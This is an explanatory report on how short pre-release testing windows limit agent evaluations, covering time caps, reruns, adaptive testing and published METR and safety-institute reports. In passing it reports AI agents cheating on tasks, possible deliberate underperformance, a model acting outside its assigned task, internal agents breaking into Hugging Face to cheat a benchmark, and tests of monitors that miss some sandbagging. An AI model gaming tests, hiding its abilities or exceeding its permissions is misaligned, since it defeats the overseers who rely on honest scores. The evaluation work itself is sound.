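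The 28-day plan reduces the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.065. It helps more by removing sources of bias, because the evaluator can find faults masked by other faults, replace invalid runs and test a checkpoint close to the released model. The longer plan can also include tasks that take an agent up to four days, which the seven-day plan has to leave out. A nine-day run would fit only if the evaluator gave up the repeat on a newer checkpoint.

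### How much a time limit costs

The capped plan is the most precise of the one-week options, so its value depends on how far the cap lowers scores. Cole and colleagues measured this directly. Their tasks include speeding up database software, designing concrete buildings and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles, and each has a time limit of four to 18 hours. A program scores the finished work on cases the agent has not seen. The scale has no pass mark; 0% is the solution the agent started with and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result.

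Six models attempted every task at the full time limit and at seven shorter limits. The shortest was 1/128 of the full limit, or about two to eight minutes. Each model ran each task four times at each shorter limit and eight times at the full limit. The table shows the average scores, in percent, at six of the eight limits.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
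| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Every model scored higher each time the time limit doubled. Halving the full limit lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 11 points, Opus 5.5's by ten, Astra's by six and Sol's by four. In a separate test with many more runs on five of the tasks, it lowered Opus's score by 11 points. The limit also changed the ranking. Astra led Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but trailed it by ten at the full limit.

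An evaluator can weigh this bias against the precision gained by combining the two into a single typical error:

**total error = √(standard error² + bias²)**

By this measure, the capped plan beats running 40 tasks with two full-length trials each only if the cap lowers the score by less than about 2.7 points. All four stronger models lost more than that on OWE-Bench. A ten-point loss would give the capped plan a total error of 0.12, compared with 0.071 for the uncapped plan. The comparison is rough because OWE-Bench measures the quality of the work, and a pass rate could fall by more or less. Still, a ten-hour cap on 20-hour runs seems like a poor choice for a strong model.

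A cap does little harm when agents fail for reasons that more time would not fix. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents whose workspace changes while they work. After the change, raising the token budget from one million to four million helped noticeably, but raising it from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 percentage points. Success rates were still only 7–12%. One common cause of failure was relying on information the change had made out of date.

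Evaluators could check whether a time cap matters by making a few runs at different limits, but such a small check can easily mislead them. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten models on four data-science competitions, with limits of four, ten and 20 minutes and five successful runs at each limit. Average performance rose with time, but in 17 of the 40 pairings of model and competition, the median score was worse at a longer limit than at a shorter one. The agents' instructions also differed between limits, so not all of this was chance. An evaluator who looked at only one or two of those 17 pairings might have concluded that more time didn't help.

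### How a stated limit changes the agent's work

A time limit can be too tight for some models even when few of their runs time out. At half of OWE-Bench's full limit, 14% of Astra's runs timed out and none of Opus 5.5's did, but the shorter limit hurt Opus 5.5 more.

Opus adjusts its pace to the time limit in its instructions. It used 60–75% of its time at every limit, from a few minutes to many hours. Fable 5.2 similarly used 82–88%, and the two GPT models worked almost until the limit each time.

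Cole and colleagues tested this by changing only the time limit. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour one, although 38 of its 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished in less than four hours. Agents could test their designs in twelve flights. Opus typically used its last flight after 51 minutes with the four-hour limit and after 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit, so the shorter limit left it less time to learn from each flight. With a 16-hour limit, it gained another 10.8 points, with a wide 95% interval of 2.1 to 19.3, and worked for 8.9 hours instead of 2.5. On a task about forecasting storm surges, doubling the limit from four hours to eight added 7.1 points. None of the runs in these longer-limit tests reached its limit.

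GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft task for about 1.6 hours whether its limit was 8 or 16 hours, and its score did not change. A time limit can therefore hurt one model's score but not another's, even on the same task.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found similar differences when they asked agents to work for a set time. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol five times and Fable 5.1 1.9 times. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, Fable 5.1's pattern implies that it would work about eight times as long, which is closer to how the Claude models behaved in OWE-Bench. Time spent is an imperfect measure of effort. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from their transcripts, 14 appeared to finish the task and then explicitly slept.

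A short time limit affects what an evaluation measures. A developer who tests a model with a ten-hour limit does not learn what it would do for a user who gives it a week.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator who wants to see a model's best work could replace each long run with several short ones and keep the best result. This gives the model more attempts in the same number of run-hours.

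In OWE-Bench, replacing one long run with two half-length runs lowered scores. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted five tasks, either once with the full time limit or twice with half of it. In the split version, the researchers kept whichever result scored better on the cases the agent could see. They repeated each comparison 48 times per model and task. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. One half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Even a perfect choice would have left the split version 3.4 points behind. Splitting lowered the score by about 13 points on a task that involved training a language model, and by almost nothing on two others where halving the time barely lowered a single run's score.

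Short runs did better in some of the tests in *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents wrote programs to control simulated robots. On the hardest set of tasks, agents had either one two-hour session or three 40-minute sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically reached their first success in 21 and 36 minutes, and they scored slightly higher with the three short sessions, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. The other three models typically needed an hour or more, and they scored between five and 24 points lower with the short sessions. One of them, Kimi K3, submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but in only 10% of its 40-minute ones.

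Splitting a token budget across sessions can also help once an agent has stopped making good progress. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.7 a total of 100 million tokens for a puzzle about packing shapes tightly, either in one long session or split across three or ten shorter ones. On their rating scale, the best of the three sessions would beat the single session about 82% of the time and the best of the ten about 89% of the time. With small budgets, one session was best.

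The researchers' explanation is that an agent improves quickly at first, then commits to an approach that it finds hard to abandon. Beyond some point, starting over helps more than continuing. For this puzzle that point came at 38 million tokens, which is why three sessions worked well. But the researchers had to measure it, because they couldn't predict it from the average pattern for a group of similar problems. An evaluator with a one-week window doesn't have time to do that for each task.

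The deciding factor in all three studies is how much of its progress an agent makes within the shorter run. An agent that needs 12 hours to solve a task will score zero however many 10-hour runs it gets. Nobody knows how long a new model needs on a task that earlier models could not do, so full-length runs are the safer default for the hardest tasks.

### Stopping runs early

A more careful way to save time is to stop only the runs that have little left to gain. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes one clear case, in which a team of agents had a budget of a billion tokens to speed up a GPU program. The team made its last improvement after 231 million tokens. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools.

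A low score partway through is a much weaker reason to stop a run. On each of four large software tasks, Zhang and colleagues' system trailed its best rival after a quarter of the token budget but led by the end. These comparisons used one run per method, because a single run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Some of the reversals may therefore be luck, although all four went the same way. Many tasks also give no partial score, so an agent that is an hour from success can look the same as one that is making no progress.

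Evaluators should therefore stop a run when the agent appears stuck, such as when it repeats the same command or makes no tool calls, but let it continue if it is only behind. As with reruns, they should set the rule in advance and apply it to every run. A stopped run counts as a failure, so the rule will slightly lower the score if it sometimes stops an agent that would have recovered.

Saving copies of the agent's work during full-length runs is often more useful than cutting the runs short. Cole and colleagues did this on two tasks and found work saved at the halfway point to be about as good as the final result of a half-length run. Evaluators can use such copies to see how quickly scores are still rising. On those tasks, scores rose by about nine points in the second quarter of a run and by two in the last, so stopping slightly earlier would have lowered scores only slightly.

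### Spending runs on the most informative tasks

Some tasks reveal more about a model than others. If every model passes a task, another pass adds almost nothing. Item response theory, which designers of school exams use to compare questions and candidates, gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability, and predicts the chance p that the model passes. In its simplest version, the information from one attempt is:

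**information = p × (1 − p)**

The information a task provides, measured as the model's chance of passing multiplied by its chance of failing, is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of passing and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance, so the harder task provides nearly three times as much information. Adaptive testing uses the results so far to estimate the model's ability, then chooses the task that provides the most information at that level.

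Choosing questions adaptively can save a lot when the evaluator can run only a few. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated scores on three safety benchmarks from about ten adaptively chosen questions, with 18–34% less error than from ten random ones and at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. With 50 questions, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study. *SecProbe* (2026) applied a similar idea to writing new cybersecurity tasks and reached its target precision with 244 tasks instead of 328.

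In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive testing on coding agents. Its initial estimate was as good as the one random testing reached after about ten tasks, but the advantage was gone by roughly 40 tasks. The initial estimate relied on earlier results for the same model in other scaffolds and for the same scaffold with other models. An unreleased model has no earlier results, and the example suite has 40 tasks, about the number at which the advantage disappeared.

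A simpler method is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks and left the ranking of agents almost unchanged. The method predicted scores much less reliably, and Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute ability. That rules it out for most release decisions, since a developer needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, not just whether it beats the previous one. It also requires full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and a large jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy.

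Long runs also make adaptive testing slow, because the evaluator has to wait for one result before choosing the next task. The wait is trivial for short questions, but ten 20-hour runs in sequence would take more than eight days. In the seven-day plan, the evaluator could adapt only once, between the two waves. It might skip second trials on tasks the model is almost certain to pass and run more trials on harder ones instead. But even unlimited trials on the same 40 tasks would lower the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.061.

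### Predicting long tasks from short ones

If short tasks could predict performance on long ones, an evaluator could drop the long tasks and finish in a few days. METR's fitted curve extrapolates from shorter tasks in this way whenever it gives a time horizon longer than the tasks in the suite. The prediction is reasonable if success keeps falling at the same rate as tasks get longer, but Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty rises unevenly.

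The OWE-Bench results show how badly wrong a forecast of this kind can be. OWE-Bench varies the time allowed on a fixed set of tasks rather than the length of the tasks, but either way the evaluator has to guess how much a model will gain from longer work. Suppose an evaluator had tested four models only up to an eighth of the full time limit and assumed that each further doubling of the time would add as many points as the last.

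| Model | Score at 1/8 | Forecast for the full limit | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22.1 | 45.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 47.1 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.4 | 29.1 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26.6 | 53.3 | 41.2 |

The forecast puts Sol first and Fable 5.2 third, but Fable 5.2 came first and Sol came last. Forecasting from the whole curve instead of the last step would be better, but there would still be little sign that the Claude models' gains were about to grow while Sol's shrank.

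Predictions from one set of tasks to another are also weak. Ge and colleagues trained a predictor on three coding benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, using models and scaffolds that were already in the training data. The best version for each benchmark rated a random success as more likely to succeed than a random failure about 70% of the time on one benchmark and 74% on another. Guessing would give 50%, and a predictor with access to the results reached 91%. The researchers call such predictions a coarse first estimate. They are good enough for planning which tasks to run, but too uncertain to replace running them.

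An evaluator who relies on short tasks can still check the forecast with a few full-length runs on long tasks, but the check will reveal only very large errors. With the variances assumed earlier, two trials on each of five long tasks give a standard error of 20 percentage points.

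## Judging a report made in a short window

Published reports show which of these cuts evaluators have made, but readers often have to piece the details together. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and evaluators have made public. The list may contain errors, because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries. It also omits evaluations with no stated length, so it may not represent the whole industry.

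### The published record

The table covers six outside evaluations that included tests of agents.

| Model and evaluator | Access | What the evaluator ran | What it left out | What it could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024), US and UK AI safety institutes | A "limited period" | Cybersecurity, biology and software tasks, with ten attempts at most agent tasks | Four of 13 machine-learning tasks, other agent designs | How capable the model could be at its best |
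| GPT-4.5 (February 2025), METR | 7 days | Quick experiments on autonomy and AI research tasks | A scaffold tuned to the model | That the model had no hidden abilities |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), METR | 15 days | METR's autonomy tasks | Anything beyond simple scaffolds | How much higher scores could go, or whether o3 had held back |
| GPT-5 (August 2025), METR | 4 weeks | The time-horizon suite, a review of the model's reasoning, two tasks of more than 20 hours | Other very long tasks, which METR mostly did not have | What would happen if progress broke sharply from the trend |
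| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR | 2 weeks | Much the same as for GPT-5 | A like-for-like test of other scaffolds | The same as for GPT-5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026), METR | A "limited time window" | Time Horizon 1.1, an unpublished machine-learning problem | Longer tasks, since only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more | How far the time horizon exceeds 16 hours |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the four evaluations in the table with a published length, only GPT-5's reached that. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but METR's work took about three weeks.

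Windows for later models have often been shorter. According to miclchen, the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 that April.

Sources can also give different lengths for the same window. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR's report gives three weeks. Both are right if the 15 days are working days. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, but Charnock and colleagues report that the institute had less than a week to evaluate the model.

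### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing but now allowed only days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change reckless.

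When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. The framework's conditional promise of outside evaluation does not address how long testers had.

The public record partly supports the story. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, while METR had six days to test o1-preview and seven to test GPT-4.5. But METR had 15 days for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released the month the story appeared, and four weeks for GPT-5 that summer.

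The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect because OpenAI recruited those experts to probe the model by hand, while much of today's testing is automated and can run in parallel. The fall from six months to one week therefore overstates how much testing was lost. But running attempts in parallel does not shorten an attempt that takes days, so short windows do more damage now than they would have in 2023.

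### Limits that came from time

When runs are short, evaluators can fix faults and repeat a full set of tests within a limited window, as they did in the joint evaluation of o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, first ran a development set, read the results by hand and adjusted their prompts and environments. They then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set, made more repairs and ran everything again.

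The testers had time for two full passes partly because they limited each attempt. The US institute stopped each cybersecurity attempt after 100 messages, and each machine-learning attempt after 100 messages or two hours of running commands. If each run took 20 hours, two passes through the example suite of 200 runs would take 160 hours on 50 slots. That is almost a week, not counting the time needed to repair the scaffold and read transcripts.

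The message limit probably lowered o1's score. As the number of messages rose, o1 kept solving more of the cybersecurity challenges, while the other models' results levelled off more clearly. Under the limit, o1 succeeded in 35% of its attempts and solved 45% of the 40 challenges at least once in ten tries, but these figures don't measure what it could have done with 500 messages.

The UK institute said that time constraints and other limitations kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's abilities. It had tried only one type of agent on its cybersecurity tasks, and the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a person's work would have cost.

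METR had a similar problem with GPT-4.5. OpenAI describes METR's work as "quick experiments" on an earlier checkpoint, in a scaffold optimised for o1. METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI's benchmark scores also put the model between GPT-4o and o1, so the estimate was probably not far off, although those scores were not independent. OpenAI could run its own tests for much longer, and gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions and up to 100 hours in some experiments. A single 100-hour attempt would have taken more than four of METR's seven days.

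TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR warned it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. Even so, METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half, above what it had projected from earlier models.

The number of days can also hide how much of a window was usable. METR published a log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

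- 4 November: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- 7 November: It receives a second checkpoint.
- 11 November: It learns that the second checkpoint is the final one.
- 12 November: It learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
- 14 November: It sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected the results in its published report after the bug warning, except where it says otherwise. The preliminary report therefore had at most about two days of fresh results, enough time for only two waves of 20-hour runs and no reruns. The earlier week was still useful for learning how the model behaved and finding broken tasks.

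Sometimes an evaluator runs out of time before it has a suitable test. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision was more informative than a weak test that found nothing would have been, because a reader could easily have mistaken that result for evidence of safety.

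### Limits that came from the tasks

METR had more time with GPT-5 than with any other model in the table, but its task suite was still too easy to answer one of its questions. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, comfortably within the range of its tasks. It also wanted to know whether models developed over the following months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or keep themselves running without human control. METR thinks a model would need a time horizon of more than 20 hours to pose a catastrophic risk in either way.

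Three months later, METR estimated the longest time horizon the suite could measure by imagining a "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes excluding seven tasks with suspected faults. Both figures are probably too high for any one agent, because they combine the luckiest results and may include cheating. METR therefore could not use the suite to determine whether a model had reached 20 hours.

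METR had two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. GPT-5 failed all five attempts at each project. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did too, but three of its five attempts at each project used an early checkpoint. The final version's two failures on each project are very weak evidence about its ability, since a model with a 78% chance of success would still fail twice in a row 5% of the time. More days would have allowed more attempts, but METR would still have had only two projects of this length.

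By March 2026, the shortage of long tasks affected the main result. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, METR considered this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR had enlarged its suite since testing GPT-5, but only five tasks took 16 hours or longer.

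The next table shows why a longer window would have helped so little. It gives the standard error of a model's average score on tasks of at least 16 hours, estimated from the variances assumed earlier.

| Tasks of 16 hours or longer | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.183 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0.173 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.082 |

Unlimited time with the five existing tasks would reduce the error by about 5%. Adding 20 tasks would more than halve it.

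Another test of Mythos Preview did run into time limits. The online note *METR* describes how METR gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview had found. Time constraints, poor judgement about which ideas were good, too little testing and overconfident conclusions all held the model back. This was a single problem, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much better the newer model is at research.

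The joint report on o1 lists much further work, but a longer window would have helped with only part of it. With more time, the institutes could have tried several agent designs, read more transcripts and had experts probe the model by hand. They would have needed new tests to cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or attacks at the level of a nation state. The UK institute's software tests included only four "long-horizon" tasks, defined as those that take an expert an hour or more. The institutes also wanted better data on how long people take to do the same tasks, which they could have collected before they received the model. Evidence of how criminals use a model can come only after its release.

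### Limits that came from access

An evaluator with enough time and good tasks may still be unable to see what it needs. Charnock and colleagues treat time, access to the model and information about it as separate matters. An evaluator with "black-box" access can send requests and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning, but cannot examine the model's internal workings, even if it is given extra weeks.

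METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's system card, such behaviour would not necessarily be detectable in them. METR could review GPT-5's reasoning, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in its results.

METR could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection that lacked zero data retention, the guarantee that the provider stores nothing the evaluator sends. METR requires that guarantee for its private tasks, which is probably why it did not read the reasoning from all its main runs. Instead, it examined 81 transcripts from other tests, including 31 from the public RE-Bench tasks. An automated monitor flagged seven runs as possible underperformance, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind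 of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could have missed some real ones.

METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that OpenAI had shared every internal tool or technique known to improve performance drastically. If that was wrong, METR could have underestimated the model no matter how long it tested.

Evaluators also need access to the version the public will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not verify the safeguards in GPT-5.5's final configuration. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed the fix. More time with the earlier configuration would not have let the institute check whether the fix worked.

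Even good access did not settle METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended mainly on how it counted runs with cheating.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A successful test shows that a model can do at least that much, and a short window can be enough to establish this lower bound. A lower bound is enough to support a finding such as OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK institute found Astra sometimes took actions outside its assigned task even when the limits were explicit, including simulated attacks on software suppliers. The behaviour clearly exists, though more testing could change the estimate of how often it happens.

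A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on the model's abilities, which is much harder to establish than a lower bound. OpenAI described its test results for GPT-4.5 as lower bounds, because better prompts, more training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more. It still rated the model's risk from autonomy as low. The scores alone could not justify that rating, but OpenAI also had the good argument that GPT-4.5 did worse than its existing models on most of these tests.

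METR tried to set an explicit upper bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated how quickly the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown, allowed for OpenAI possibly already using similar models internally, and took a result near the top of the range. This gave a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and concluded that the risk over the next six months was low.

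The bound seems to have held for OpenAI. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, published two months after the forecast period ended, was 11.3 hours, though it was very uncertain. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in March, so the bound would have been wrong if applied to the whole industry. METR had also assumed no major breakthrough, and a short test of one model cannot rule one out.

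### What to look for in a report

The table lists the details that matter most, with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a worked example.

| Detail | What to check | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Days of access | How long the evaluator had a working version | Two weeks in total, but two days between the bug warning and the preliminary report |
| Checkpoint | Whether the tested version is the released one | Final checkpoint for the main results, with some long attempts on an earlier one |
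| Tasks dropped | How many, which kinds and why | Seven suspect tasks stayed in the main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, which rises to 3 hours 28 minutes without them |
| Trials per task | Whether one lucky or unlucky run could decide a result | 385 runs on the longer tasks, or about four for each |
| Time and token limits | Whether scores were still rising at the limit | 32 million tokens per run, with only modest gains after 5 million |
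| Scaffold rounds | Whether the last round still raised scores | Number of rounds not given, but two other scaffolds seemed to do worse |
| Invalid runs | How many, and how the evaluator counted them | METR counted 14 runs with cheating as failures, and the estimate rises to about 3 hours 50 minutes if they count as successes |
| Type of claim | Whether it is a lower or an upper bound | An upper bound for six months, if OpenAI's statements are true and there is no breakthrough |

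Readers sometimes have to work out these details themselves. The joint report on o1 lists nine machine-learning tasks in its methods but gives results for only eight, and its averages match those eight. It also reports o1's success rate on "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks as 46% in one place and 36% in another. Neither discrepancy changes the overall picture of o1, but the second matters when comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 46%.

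Averages can also hide problems concentrated in a few tasks. METR found cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts overall, but in five of 24 attempts at one task, speeding up a program for a graphics chip. OpenAI warns in its GPT-4.5 system card that its margins of error cover only the variation between attempts at the same problems and may be too narrow for small sets of problems.

It also helps to check whether the conclusion holds under less favourable analysis choices. METR recalculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon without the seven suspect tasks and with cheating counted as success. The estimate nearly doubled to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. Even the top of that interval was below 20 hours, so METR's conclusion about the current model did not depend on either choice. If a report gives only a score and omits the limits, the scaffold work and the invalid runs,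 a reader should treat the score as a lower bound at best, since unnoticed cheating could have inflated it.

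## Moving work outside the window

METR had only two projects longer than 20 hours when it tested GPT-5, and a longer testing window would not have given it more. But evaluators can do much of their work months before access begins, because it does not depend on the new model. They can continue other work while the developer uses the model internally, or after the public release.

### Building and timing long tasks

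Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and wants two experts to complete each one so that no estimate depends on a single person. These human baselines would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, and more in practice because some attempts fail. Twenty experts working full time would need at least four weeks, and they could start only after other people had designed and built the tasks.

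At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the baselines would cost $160,000. Specialists charge more and failed attempts cost money too, so the total could easily exceed a million dollars. A well-funded evaluator can afford that. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

The time is a bigger problem. If the work takes six months and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models' time horizon will rise from 27 hours to about 86, and those models will probably pass most of the new 32-hour tasks. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks, at 86 hours per baseline, would take 8,600 hours, and the evaluator would still need harder tasks to find the models' limit. Evaluators therefore have to build tasks for the models they expect to be testing when the tasks are ready.

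The evaluator can collect some of the human baselines after the window opens. Scoring an agent's attempt doesn't require knowing how long a person needs for the task, so the evaluator can start with experts' estimates and correct the time horizon later. But early human attempts also expose ambiguous instructions and scoring programs that reject correct work. Fixing these faults in advance avoids reruns during the window.

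### Practising on older models and early checkpoints

An evaluator can do some of the scaffold work before the window opens, using a model that is already public. In the two-week example, four rounds take eight days. Doing two of them early would free four days, enough to repeat all 200 main runs.

Repairs to sandboxes, tools and scoring programs should mostly carry over to the new model. Prompts and context handling may not. METR's basic scaffold, for example, made o1-preview look weaker than older models. It therefore seems sensible to reserve time for at least one full-length round with the new model, even if the scaffold worked well on the last one.

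Early checkpoints are usually closer to the released model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to test them. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as reaching a certain stage of development or amount of training compute.

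The main weakness of testing an early checkpoint is that a later one may behave differently. If an early checkpoint completes a dangerous task, the released model can probably do so too, at least for someone who gets past its safeguards. But early tests do little to establish an upper bound on the released model's abilities, because later training may supply a skill the early checkpoint lacked.

Early results can still help an evaluator decide what to repeat. Suppose an early checkpoint fails all five trials on each of the ten hardest tasks. Repeating those trials on the final checkpoint takes 50 runs, which fit into one 20-hour wave on 50 slots. One or two passes could be luck, but several passes on several tasks would show that the model had improved. The evaluator could then spend the rest of the window on similar tasks.

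### Testing while the developer uses the model

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that this is one reason pre-release testing is inadequate, and that developers also need to monitor internal use better. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case with a recent example. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo points out that this problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint could not have caught it.

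Apollo and others want developers to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This would suit long tasks well because evaluators could repeat a nine-day run or do another round of scaffold work without having to stop for a release date. They might also be able to read the records of real projects that internal agents had worked on for days, which would show failures that a test suite misses.

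Anthropic and OpenAI began such arrangements in autumn 2026. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged communications, and Anthropic generally withholds details of model architecture because METR may also work with its competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

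OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations in November. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

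The OpenAI assessments initially focus on alignment and safeguards. They may reveal a lot about how a model behaves inside the company, but they don't replace measuring what the model can do on a 40-hour task.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. These would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* similarly finds periodic assessments of a company "much more promising" for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its release. METR's October 2026 proposal for embedded assessments aims to better inform the public about how people could lose control of AI that companies are still developing.

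Useful work of this kind can be done in weeks. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had run a similar three-week test at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

Embedding also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will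 pay for Accenture's work. Even an independent evaluator may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

A separate METR project shows what evaluators can do with more time. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It studied the company's pace of research rather than one model's scores on a set of tasks.

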